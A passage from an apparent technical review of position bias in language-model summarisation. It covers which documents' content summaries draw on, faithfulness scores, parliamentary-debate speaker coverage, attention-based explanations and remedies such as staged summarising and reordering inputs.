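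Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents for GPT-4o, ranking their importance by similarity to the reference summary. The figures are faithfulness scores out of 100:

| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
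| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Summary of a Haystack | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

They conclude that summaries were generally most faithful with the documents in their original order or with the important ones first. Their figures do not support the claim about putting important documents first, which was never the best of the three sorted orders. On both kinds of scientific paper, the middle was the best place. The middle was clearly worse on Multi-XScience. On the 100-document collections, moving the important documents from first to last raised the score by 21.9 points, which fits GPT-4o's bias towards late documents in Laban and colleagues' test.

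The differences on ArXiv, PubMed and Multi-News may be noise, since they are at most 3.2 points and were measured on 100 examples per dataset. Multi-News documents come in random order, so the original score should lie between the scores for the best and worst arrangements, but it is higher than the scores for all three arrangements.

### How the curve changes with input length

Wan and colleagues then fed in the documents one at a time, asking for a new summary after each addition. On Multi-XScience, whose sets average about 800 words, faithfulness fell as documents were added. On PubMed and ArXiv, with inputs of about 2,900 and 5,800 words, it fell and then recovered. On Multi-News it rose steadily for most models. Wan and colleagues suggest that models "switch modes" at a certain length and concentrate on the documents added later.

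This would explain why short inputs tend to show only lead bias and longer ones a U-shape. But the scoring method could also explain the recovery. Each summary sentence keeps its best score across all the documents, so adding documents creates more chances to find support for it and can never lower the summary's score. The test also compares datasets that differ in much more than length.

### Automatic judges are sensitive to order too

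The model that judges faithfulness may itself have a position bias. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on summaries that people had already marked as faithful or unfaithful. They changed only the order of the source documents, so the correct verdicts stayed the same. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

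On Multi-News, GPT-4o scored 52.2% with the articles in their original order and 60.0% with the most relevant one first. On chemistry papers, its score fell from 63.4% to 57.4% when the most relevant section moved to the middle. The largest change on each of the five datasets ranged from 2.4 to 7.8 points. No position was best on every dataset, but on average the score changed most from the original when the relevant document was in the middle.

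GPT-4's preference for the second of two summaries causes a similar problem. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in only about 60% of cases.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately and keeping the highest score, because document order cannot affect a judge that sees one document at a time. This is only slightly less accurate on average, at 63.3% against 64.1% for GPT-4o reading all the documents at once. They used this method with MiniCheck for their position curves.

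MiniCheck's accuracy limits how reliable those curves are. It agreed well with people on PubMed (84.8%), moderately on ArXiv (62.3%) and poorly on Multi-News (56.6%), and on DiverseSumm it did no better than guessing (49.3%). The PubMed curve is therefore the most reliable, though its agreement figure comes from only 40 summaries. When GPT-4o scored a subset of the summaries instead, the curves for PubMed, ArXiv and Multi-News were still U-shaped.

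### Mistakes that trace back to the last documents

A recency effect appears in where mistakes come from. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) reused the planted facts from *Summary of a Haystack* to test five models, all since replaced: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. They gave the models sets of two to ten documents and asked for bullet points on one subtopic.

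A bullet point counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the planted facts on the subtopic. Belem and colleagues traced these bullet points to input documents by looking for any shared run of 50 characters, about eight or nine words. With ten documents, the hallucinations of three of the five models matched the last documents slightly more often. This was clearest for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini in news, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama in conversations.

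"Hallucination" is a misleading name for most of these bullet points, because a statement with a 50-character match is at least partly copied from the source. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullet points by hand and found that most of the errors were statements that were too general or unrelated to the subtopic. In the news summaries, misrepresented details accounted for 9 to 37% of the errors and fabrications for at most 9%. The recency effect is therefore mostly a tendency to choose the wrong material from late documents.

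The tracing also misses paraphrases, and it covers only the mistakes. If a model copied more from late documents in general, more of its mistakes would trace to them even if those documents were no more error-prone. The order of writing may also contribute, because bullet points further down a summary were less accurate, apart from a few vague opening remarks, and a model that worked through its input in order would reach the last documents while writing those later points.

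Adding documents increased omissions more than errors. With ten documents instead of two, the models found a significantly smaller share of the planted facts, while the share of mistaken bullet points changed by no more than about five points for every model except Gemini.

### How the three patterns fit together

Summaries can copy less from later documents, report the middle ones least accurately and still make more mistakes with the last ones, because these three measures count different things. The invented figures below describe 100 sentences that a model wrote about five documents.

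| Document | Sentences drawn from it | Sentences it supports | Share supported | Supported but off the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 2 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 78% | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 92% | 4 |

The number of extracted sentences falls steadily from 30 to 13. The share of supported sentences falls and then rises, because it depends on their accuracy, not their number. Off-subject sentences increase towards the end. Belem and colleagues would count them as hallucinations, while Wan and colleagues would count them as faithful because the source supports them.

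The actual findings come from different models and tasks, so the example shows only that one summariser could produce all three patterns. Input length could also explain some of the difference, since PoliSum's inputs are about as long as a news article, while ten of Laban and colleagues' documents total around 10,000 tokens.

### Speakers in European Parliament debates

When a summary of a parliamentary debate neglects a document, it leaves out a person's contribution. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) evaluated summaries of 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 members. The summaries came from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and the smaller open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The three commercial models came out in 2025 and have since been superseded.

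Ordinary scores barely notice when a summary gives a view to the wrong person. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with three speakers arguing about spending on doughnuts. Reversing two speakers' opinions lowered the summary's BERTScore only from 0.79 to 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62. They therefore measured each speaker separately:

1. Another model, Qwen3, reads only the finished summary and writes down everything it attributes to a given speaker.
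2. BERTScore compares that account with the original speech.
3. A speaker whom the summary omits scores zero.

In the doughnut example, reversing the opinions now lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three experts checked 30 of Qwen3's extractions and judged 96% accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores for each model:

$$\text{logit}(\mu) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

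Here *μ* is the expected score and *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A positive *β*₂ makes the curve U-shaped. The table gives the scores that their coefficients imply for the opening, middle and end of a debate. "One pass" means the model summarised the whole debate at once. "In stages" refers to the method explained below.

| Model | One pass: opening | Middle | End | In stages: opening | Middle | End |
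|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When summarising in one pass, all five models represented speakers in the middle less well than those at the opening. Sonnet 4's score for a middle speaker was well under half its score for an opening speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma favoured speakers at the end and omitted many in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues say that every model neglects the middle, but GPT-5's curve declines mildly and its *β*₂ is not statistically significant.

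In debates, rapporteurs, the Commission and the party groups' lead speakers usually talk early, and a good summary might give them more space. Since the speeches weren't shuffled, some of the advantage of speaking early may be deserved. The small models' drop to almost nothing for later speeches is harder to justify.

The staged method separates a speaker's place in the debate from the final piece of writing:

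1. Summarise each speech on its own under fixed headings, including the issue, the position taken, the argument and the proposal.
2. Summarise all the issues together, then all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals.
3. Merge these four thematic summaries into one.

This flattened the curve for every model and raised the middle speakers' scores. For the Claude models it also lowered the opening speakers' scores, so part of the flattening comes from covering those speakers less.

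The version without step 2 worked much less well. It had no significant effect on the shape of the Claude models' curves, and it made the bias worse for Phi-4 and Gemma. Phi-4's fitted scores became 0.17 at the opening, 0.08 in the middle and 0.55 at the end. Cunningham and colleagues' claim that working in stages consistently solves the problem therefore holds only for the version with thematic summaries. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not change the position effect. With GPT-5 it lowered the opening speakers' fitted score from 0.50 to 0.32.

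Speakers of languages with less text online were also represented less well, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Speaking order consistently had a larger effect. Left-of-centre parties were represented better than others, most visibly in the Claude models' summaries. The gap was mainly in how much of a speech the summary included, and much less in whether it misrepresented the speaker. Phi-4 showed this preference only when it summarised in stages, because its one-pass summaries omitted too many speakers for a difference between parties to be visible.

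### Evidence from 2026

The closest test of 2026 models is *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, where GPT-5.4 showed no U-shaped pattern. Longer videos did not consistently change the gap between its coverage of the middle two videos and the outer two. The middle two went from 1.2 points above the outer two to 2.0 points below for leisure videos, and from 0.8 below to 0.5 above for household videos. According to the paper, a stronger model can show a larger bias simply because it reports more detail from the positions it favours.

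*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries scored higher, and the gap was wider for longer papers. In informativeness it grew from 0.18 points on the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 on the longest third, and in faithfulness from 0.26 to 0.57. The study suggests that the models neglected the middle of the papers, which would explain the pattern, but it did not measure which parts they missed.

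Length also affects which sources AI search covers. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) measured how much of each cited page appeared in the answer. Short pages were under-represented by 13.4 percentage points in OpenAI's Search GPT and 17.7 in Google's AI Overviews. Deas and McKeown found only a slight preference for longer passages on PoliSum, where all the texts are brief. In search results, where page lengths vary far more, a short source may be under-represented wherever it appears in the list.

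## Why early documents get more weight

A model could take less from later documents because of its training text, the way its layers pass information along, the demands of writing a short summary, the layout of the prompt, or the method of choosing each word. These causes lead to different predictions, so some experiments can tell them apart.

### Habits learned from training text

A summariser of news can do well by using the opening, where the important sentences usually are. When Kedzie and colleagues hid this pattern by shuffling sentences in training, their extractors did worse than copying the opening. Large language models learn from far more varied text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Developers usually then train this base model on instructions and answers to make a chat model. If writers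 tend to put their main points first, a model could learn to rely on openings during pre-training.

Ravaut and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on their five datasets with long inputs. Position bias was stronger in the base versions, and they suggest that models acquire it in pre-training. Some of the gap may come from the prompt, which was an instruction, because base models are not trained to follow instructions and are more likely to repeat the text than to summarise it.

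Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in question answering and found that MPT-30B had a U-shaped accuracy curve both before and after instruction training. They suggest that base models learn how to use long inputs by training on web text with a similar format, such as questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

Instruction training is therefore probably not the origin of the bias. But a base model reflects both its training text and its architecture, so neither comparison shows which of the two is responsible.

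In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on random lists of 64 nouns rather than natural text. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, and in another, only the last one to seven words.

Models trained on the first task recalled almost everything but usually started from the beginning of the list. Models trained on the second task favoured the end. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, its recall curve became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but now started from either end.

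The recency effect matches what the training rewarded, since the second task most often required the last words, but the primacy effect doesn't, since the first task gave every word equal importance.

### How causal attention favours early text

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens available to it, and the weights add up to 1. In a decoder, the design behind most large language models, a causal mask limits the available tokens to the token itself and those before it. A token can therefore influence only itself and later tokens, so the first token can influence the whole sequence.

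With a single layer, this need not favour the beginning. The bias builds up when layers are stacked:

1. In the first layer, the last token takes information directly from every earlier token.
2. In the second layer, it does so again, but each of those tokens now also contains information from the tokens before it.
3. The first token's information therefore arrives by many routes, and information from late tokens by only a few.

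Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates this for an untrained network, where each token divides its attention about equally among the tokens it can see. For an input of four tokens, the calculation gives these shares of influence on the last one:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
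| Three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Three layers with residual connections | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Residual connections (last row) let each token keep part of its existing representation instead of replacing it at every layer. In this example they account for half the weight.

For a long input and *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of text at relative position *x*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

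$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With ten documents of equal length, the first would have 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two and 60% with three. The formula depends on relative position, not input length, so causal attention could produce a decline even on inputs as short as PoliSum's.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a more general result that doesn't need equal attention. Let *P* be the share of token *i*'s information that comes from token *j* after *t* layers. Then

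$$P^{(t)}(i,j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

for every token after the first, where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The bracket is smaller for later tokens, so their share shrinks faster as layers accumulate, and in the limit the first token supplies everything. The proof relies on attention weights never being exactly zero, which leaves every route from the first token open.

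Small attention-only networks were trained to find the label attached to an item in a list of eight. In the test for position bias, the same item appeared in two places, with the correct label beside only one of them, and accuracy was compared before and after swapping the two. The networks favoured earlier places, and more so with more layers, even though the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists.

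Two-layer networks with positional encodings, which tell a model where tokens stand, developed a U-shaped pattern when the answer in each training list was either first or last. They didn't develop one when the answer was always first, always in the middle or always last. In this setting the architecture was enough to produce primacy, but the U-shape also required biased data.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) examined four models and found that primacy was strongest in the early layers. The weight on recent tokens grew with depth, until the final layer concentrated almost entirely on the preceding token. This doesn't directly contradict the idea that the causal mask increases the focus on early text with depth, because a token in a late layer already contains information from earlier tokens. But a theory based only on the mask leaves out much of what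 trained models do.

### Residual connections and positional encodings

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added residual connections to the attention-only theory and estimated their strength in each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. It compared the theory's predictions with each input token's measured influence, meaning how much a tiny change to that token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09 of the input's length, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. Measured influence was often U-shaped, with tokens near the start and end of the input having more influence than those in the middle.

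Chowdhury found that in a 24-layer version of the Qwen2 model with random weights, the first and last of 2,048 tokens had far more influence than those in the middle. The trained version had the same overall U-shape, with sharp spikes added. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes lined up with the boundaries between them, and each excerpt had a smaller U-shape. This might help explain why models in Rahimi and colleagues' swap test chose sentences from the same places within an article whether it came first or second.

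These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a U-shape needs biased training data. But they measured accuracy in attention-only networks, while Chowdhury measured influence in networks with residual connections. A token can have a lot of influence without making an answer more accurate, and Chowdhury says the measure doesn't directly track retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the link to performance for future work.

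It is even harder to link influence to what a summary includes. Residual connections create a peak in influence at the last token. In a summarising prompt, this is usually the end of the instruction, and once the model starts writing, it is the latest word of the summary. This peak is therefore a poor explanation for extra use of the last document.

Positional encodings offer a better one, because their effect can extend over a longer stretch. One type, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Wu and colleagues calculated that with a penalty of *m* per token and *t* layers, influence peaks at a distance of about

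$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With ten layers and a strong penalty of 0.8, the peak is about 8 tokens back. With a penalty of 0.01, it is about 1,000 tokens back, which could be in an early document. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards recent text, and more layers move it towards the beginning.

RoPE, a widely used alternative, encodes distance by rotating the vectors that determine attention. Wu and colleagues show that it can also weaken attention to distant tokens, though much less strongly. Chowdhury found that RoPE makes no difference in an untrained network, where the vectors point in random directions. The two results are compatible if RoPE begins to have an effect as training gives those directions meaning.

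### Attention sinks

Trained models often give the first token a large share of their attention regardless of its content, and a token treated this way is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that begins the input.

The causal mask makes the first token an obvious candidate for extra weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, while attention to other tokens never changes its content. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) adds that the first token already stands out statistically in a randomly initialised network, and suggests that training then builds on this difference.

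Training also plays a part. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models for *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The sink emerged after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and changing the data or the training objective could move it to other tokens. No sink formed when they replaced the usual attention calculation with one whose weights don't have to add up to 1. With the usual calculation, a model that has nothing relevant to attend to must still put the weight somewhere.

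An attention sink is weak evidence that a model uses its first document. Barbero and colleagues examined a part of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there was no apostrophe, that part attended to the opening marker, which contributed very little to the result, so it did almost nothing at that step. They argue that sinks help by limiting how much tokens mix, which would work against the build-up of early influence that Wu and colleagues describe.

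Attention sinks don't explain the difference in position bias between base and chat models either. Ravaut and colleagues found different amounts of position bias in the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, but Gu and colleagues found that sinks were about equally common in both versions. They measured the share of attention heads, the separate attention calculations within each layer, that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In the 7B model the share was 92.5% for the base version and 92.9% for the chat version, and in the 13B model it was 91.7% and 90.9%.

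Salvatore and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that attention sinks matter. When they disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, while recall of the last few words hardly changed. However, disrupting whole layers may remove other abilities too, and it made no significant difference to the Llama model when it had to complete a sequence taken from anywhere in the list.

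### Short summaries and repeated facts

A one-sentence summary has to leave out most of the input. This can make a position preference more visible, but it doesn't determine which end of the input the model favours. Chhabra and colleagues' Reddit data showed that compression alone was a poor explanation for their XSum result.

The order in which a summariser writes could explain why the bias favours early documents. Salvatore and colleagues' models tended to start at the beginning of a list and move forwards. A summariser that worked through its documents in the same way and stopped at a length limit would cover the early ones best. If so, coverage should decline less steeply with document order in longer summaries.

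Repetition can produce a decline with no preference for position at all. Suppose three documents report a fire at a paper mill:

- Document 1: a fire closed the mill, nobody was hurt, and the mill employs 300 people.
- Document 2: a fire closed the mill, nobody was hurt, and an electrical fault was the cause.
- Document 3: a fire closed the mill, nobody was hurt, and it will reopen in March.

A perfect summary contains all five different facts. Suppose that each fact takes six words and that the summary states the two shared facts as document 1 does. The other documents phrase them differently and have only three of the six words in common with document 1. Ignoring chance matches, the measures give:

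| Measure | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document's facts that reach the summary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Summary facts that the document supports | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Summary facts credited to the first document that states them | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Extraction coverage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two rows are flat, while the last two show a large drop after the first document. Reordering the documents doesn't solve the problem, because whichever comes first still gets credit for the shared facts and probably supplies their wording too. An order-swap experiment would therefore show an advantage for first place, even though readers learn the same five facts every time. Order does affect the wording, but that does no harm here.

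With more documents, the decline can be gradual. If each important fact had a 50% chance of appearing in each document, half the facts would first appear in the first document, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third.

Question-based source coverage (the first row) avoids this problem, but methods that credit a single source are vulnerable to it. In Ravaut and colleagues' sentence alignment, for instance, when two source sentences state the same fact in the same words, only one gets credit. If the program breaks ties by taking the earliest sentence, the credit goes to the earlier document.

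The drop after the first article in Ma's results with Gemini resembles the last row of the table. Repetition is less likely to explain the PoliSum results, since passages on the same side often make different arguments. When Rahimi and colleagues swapped the order of two unrelated articles, which share no facts, the first article usually had no advantage. This would be expected if repetition were the main reason the first document gets more weight, although the wording of the prompt may also have played a part.

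### Instructions after the documents

A model starts writing its summary at the end of the prompt. If the instruction comes last, the final document is the nearest source text, so positional encodings that weaken attention to distant tokens would favour it. If this explains the recency effect, moving the instruction to the beginning should change the effect, as should placing a long passage of other text between the last document and the instruction.

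Ravaut and colleagues put an instruction both before and after the text, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues found that stating the question before the documents as well as after them hardly changed question-answering results. Salvatore and colleagues put the cue at the end of their lists in both training and testing, and the recency effect appeared when the task rewarded the last words. Their combined task also had the cue at the end but produced both primacy and recency, so the cue's location alone doesn't determine the pattern.

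These experiments make the instruction's position look like a contributor at most. None of them isolates it in summarisation.

### Choosing the next word

At each step a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding method picks one. If random choices caused the bias, removing the randomness should remove the bias.

Ravaut and colleagues tested three methods with Llama-2-7B and Xgen-7B on scientific papers and government reports:

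- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Top-k sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, here 50.
- Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, here 0.95.

The curves had similar shapes under all three decoding methods, for both bigrams and aligned sentences. Top-k sampling ran at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours probable tokens, so it was close to greedy decoding. Top-p sampling at a temperature of 1.0 allowed much more variety and is the more informative comparison. PoliSum's models also showed their decline under greedy decoding, so sampling is an unlikely cause there.

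The test covers only two models of similar size. It also doesn't rule out that the text already written affects what comes next, because every method generates the summary one token at a time. Belem and colleagues found that bullet points further down a summary were less accurate, so what a model has already written may influence what it takes from the source next.

### Which causes the evidence separates

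The causal mask can't be the whole explanation. BART, LED and PRIMERA strongly favoured the first group of tweets in Olabisi and Agrawal's test, yet their encoders process text in both directions. Training on news is a more plausible cause for these models, along with truncation for BART. Models with a causal mask also differ in their position bias, as Ravaut and colleagues' test with one relevant document showed.

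News text isn't necessary for primacy either. Wu and colleagues' networks developed it when trained on random items with no position bias. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) studies it in networks that had no Transformer attention and were trained on no human-written text. That paper argues that primacy in Transformers must come from their training data or the design of the task, because the architecture has no built-in representation of order. This overlooks the causal mask, which introduces an order even without positional encodings.

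Salvatore and colleagues trained two other types of network on their list-recall task to isolate the effect of processing text in order. A recurrent network, which handles one token at a time, began recall at the start of the list, as GPT-2 did. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin at any position. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the networks' design. But T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than the causal mask, and recalling a list involves no judgement about what is important.

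For large language models summarising real documents, nobody has yet cleanly separated the effects of training data from those of architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesises that hidden bias in general training data causes models to neglect the middle of their input, and retrains Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers can be anywhere in a long input. An improvement after such training doesn't show that the original data caused the neglect, because new data could also compensate for a bias in the architecture. A more direct test would train the same decoder twice, once on ordinary text and once on collections of documents in random order, and then compare the two models' summaries under every order of the input documents.

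## Remedies for language models

Researchers have not settled why language models favour certain positions, so most remedies work around the bias instead of removing its source. Users can reword the prompt, split the task into smaller ones, or run it several times with the documents in different orders. Changing how a model attends to its input requires access to its weights, which rules out most commercial models.

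### Telling the model where to look

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the prompt. Ravaut and colleagues tested one on MiddleSum, a benchmark of 225 texts whose important content comes late. To build it, they matched the reference summaries with sentences in the full source and kept a text only if the first matching sentence began at least 1,200 words in. The benchmark contains 50 ArXiv papers, 50 PubMed papers, 50 government reports, 50 sets of news articles and 25 television transcripts. The filter only removes texts with important content near the start, so despite its name MiddleSum can also include texts whose important content is at the end.

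The extra sentence instructed the models to also pay attention to the middle of the input. It lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.2 to 1.0 points for four of the five models and raised it for Xgen-7B, from 8.92 to 9.79. It did not noticeably reduce Llama-2-13B's reliance on word pairs from the opening.

Wan and colleagues got somewhat better results with GPT-4o, which they told to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents, and they call such prompts moderately effective. The "middle" prompt raised the faithfulness score of the middle document on ArXiv papers and on the ten-article sets of DiverseSumm. But the prompts often raised scores for parts of the input that the prompt did not mention. On PubMed papers, the middle sections scored best with the "top" prompt. The main evidence that the "top" prompt works is a higher score for the last document on four of five datasets. The prompts may simply have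 changed how GPT-4o wrote in general. Wan and colleagues did not tune the wording rigorously, so other phrasings might work better.

A focus prompt also requires the user to know where the important content is. Asking for balanced coverage avoids this requirement. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* tested an instruction to give each video equal attention on two open models. The instruction had no stable effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. With InternVL3.5-8B, it made coverage of cooking videos more even across positions, partly by lowering coverage of the first and last videos. In parliamentary debates, Cunningham and colleagues' equal-attention prompt left the position effect unchanged.

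Asking for longer summaries didn't help either. On the longer household videos, the middle two trailed the outer two by 2.45 points with four sentences requested per video, and by 4.22 points with six. The model used much of the extra length on the videos it already covered best.

Another option is to show the model all the videos but request only one summary at a time. With InternVL3.5-14B and four videos, this raised coverage at the weakest positions by 2.87 points and lengthened the summaries there by 1.26 sentences. With two videos, coverage at the weakest position fell by 4.09 points. The gain with four videos may be partly due to chance, because the weakest positions were identified from the first set of results, and a position that scored low partly by chance will tend to improve in any second run. The method also takes more computation, since ten articles would need ten requests that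 each contain the whole set.

Two details of the prompt mattered more than the appeal for balance:

- **Numbering.** When labels started at zero, the model tended to confuse "video 1" with the first video. Starting at one raised coverage of the second video by 4.18 points.
- **Placement.** Moving the instruction from before the videos to after them lowered InternVL3.5-14B's coverage by 4.29 points with two videos. In a manual check of suspicious sentences, 96 described the wrong video, compared with 52 when the instruction came first.

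The placement trial compared overall coverage and mix-ups between videos, so it does not show whether an instruction at the end causes a recency effect.

### Summarising in stages

A model can also summarise a long text in pieces rather than reading it all at once. Ravaut and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both of which first divide the input into *k* consecutive blocks, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ.

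Hierarchical summarising writes a summary of each block and then a summary of those summaries:

$$y_i = \text{LLM}(x_i), \qquad y = \text{LLM}(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

Incremental summarising keeps one running summary and revises it after each block, starting from an empty one:

$$y_i = \text{LLM}(y_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y = y_k$$

Both methods should take less computation than a single pass. A Transformer compares each token in a text with the others, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Ravaut and colleagues estimate that writing a summary of *l* tokens from an input of *n* tokens takes work proportional to *l* × *n*². Splitting the input into blocks of *m* tokens gives *n*/*m* blocks, each taking *l* × *m*², for a total of *l* × *n* × *m*. A text of 12,000 tokens in blocks of 2,000 would need a sixth of the work.

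Customers who pay by the token, however, would pay least for a single pass. Suppose every summary in this example has 300 tokens. A single pass reads 12,000 tokens and writes 300. The hierarchical method reads 13,800, because its final step also reads the six block summaries, and writes 2,100. The incremental method reads 13,500 and writes 1,800. Its steps also have to run one after another, whereas the hierarchical method can write its block summaries at the same time.

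Ravaut and colleagues used blocks of 1,500 words, about 2,000 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores on MiddleSum:

| Model | Context window in tokens | One pass | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| Xgen-7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

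Mistral-7B gained the most, and GPT-3.5 did worse with either method than in a single pass.

The type of text mattered too. The next table uses A3CU, the metric that looks for the reference's individual facts, and averages the five models' scores:

| Type of text | One pass | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 13.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| PubMed papers | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
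| Government reports | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Television transcripts | 9.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Sets of news articles | 15.2 | 11.4 | 10.6 |

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that the staged methods work well on scientific papers, perhaps because papers have clear sections, but seem to harm summaries of other texts. The harm is clearest on the benchmark's only multi-document dataset, a set of news articles, where all five models scored lower with both methods. This is discouraging because document order matters most when summarising several documents. The scores may have dropped because articles on the same event repeat its main facts, which helps a model recognise what is important. A model that sees only one block at a time misses much of that repetition.

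On government reports, incremental summarising raised ROUGE-2 for all five models, by 2.3 to 7.0 points, but lowered A3CU for three of them.

The gains on MiddleSum are also weak evidence that the staged methods reduce position bias. The texts average about 11,300 tokens, so a single pass through Llama-2 covers only about the first third. The staged methods process the whole text, and the improvement could come simply from covering more of it. GPT-3.5, whose window holds most of these texts, did not improve. However, both staged methods noticeably reduced the share of Llama-2-13B's word pairs that came from the opening, so they did change where its summaries drew from.

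Wan and colleagues avoided the truncation problem by testing GPT-4o on inputs that fitted its window. They merged document summaries two at a time or all at once, and also tried incremental updating. All these methods gave less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt on every dataset. Incremental updating also introduced its own bias, leaving some middle documents in ArXiv, PubMed and DiverseSumm with no summary sentences attributed to them. Wan and colleagues explain that the model tended either to keep its first summary or to concentrate on the latest document.

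The two studies suggest that staged summarising helps a model that cannot read the whole input or reads long inputs badly, but lowers the quality of summaries from a model that can read the whole input well. The design of the stages also matters. In the European Parliament debates, staging flattened the position curves of all the models only when it included a step that summarised by theme.

Document order still matters when a model summarises in stages. The final step of the hierarchical method reads the block summaries in sequence, so it can favour the first ones, although its input is much shorter. Incremental updating makes order more important, because the earlier a document is read, the more revisions its content has to survive.

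### Shuffling the documents and combining the results

If no order is neutral, a model can summarise the documents in several orders and combine the results. Using every possible order would treat all positions equally, but *n* documents have *n*! orders:

| Documents | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 7 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |

At ten seconds per summary, running all the orders of ten documents one after another would take 420 days.

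Wan and colleagues generated a summary for every possible order of an input's documents or sections, then asked GPT-4o to merge the summaries. Most inputs had five documents or sections, so each needed 120 summaries. The merged summaries were less faithful than those from the ordinary prompt.

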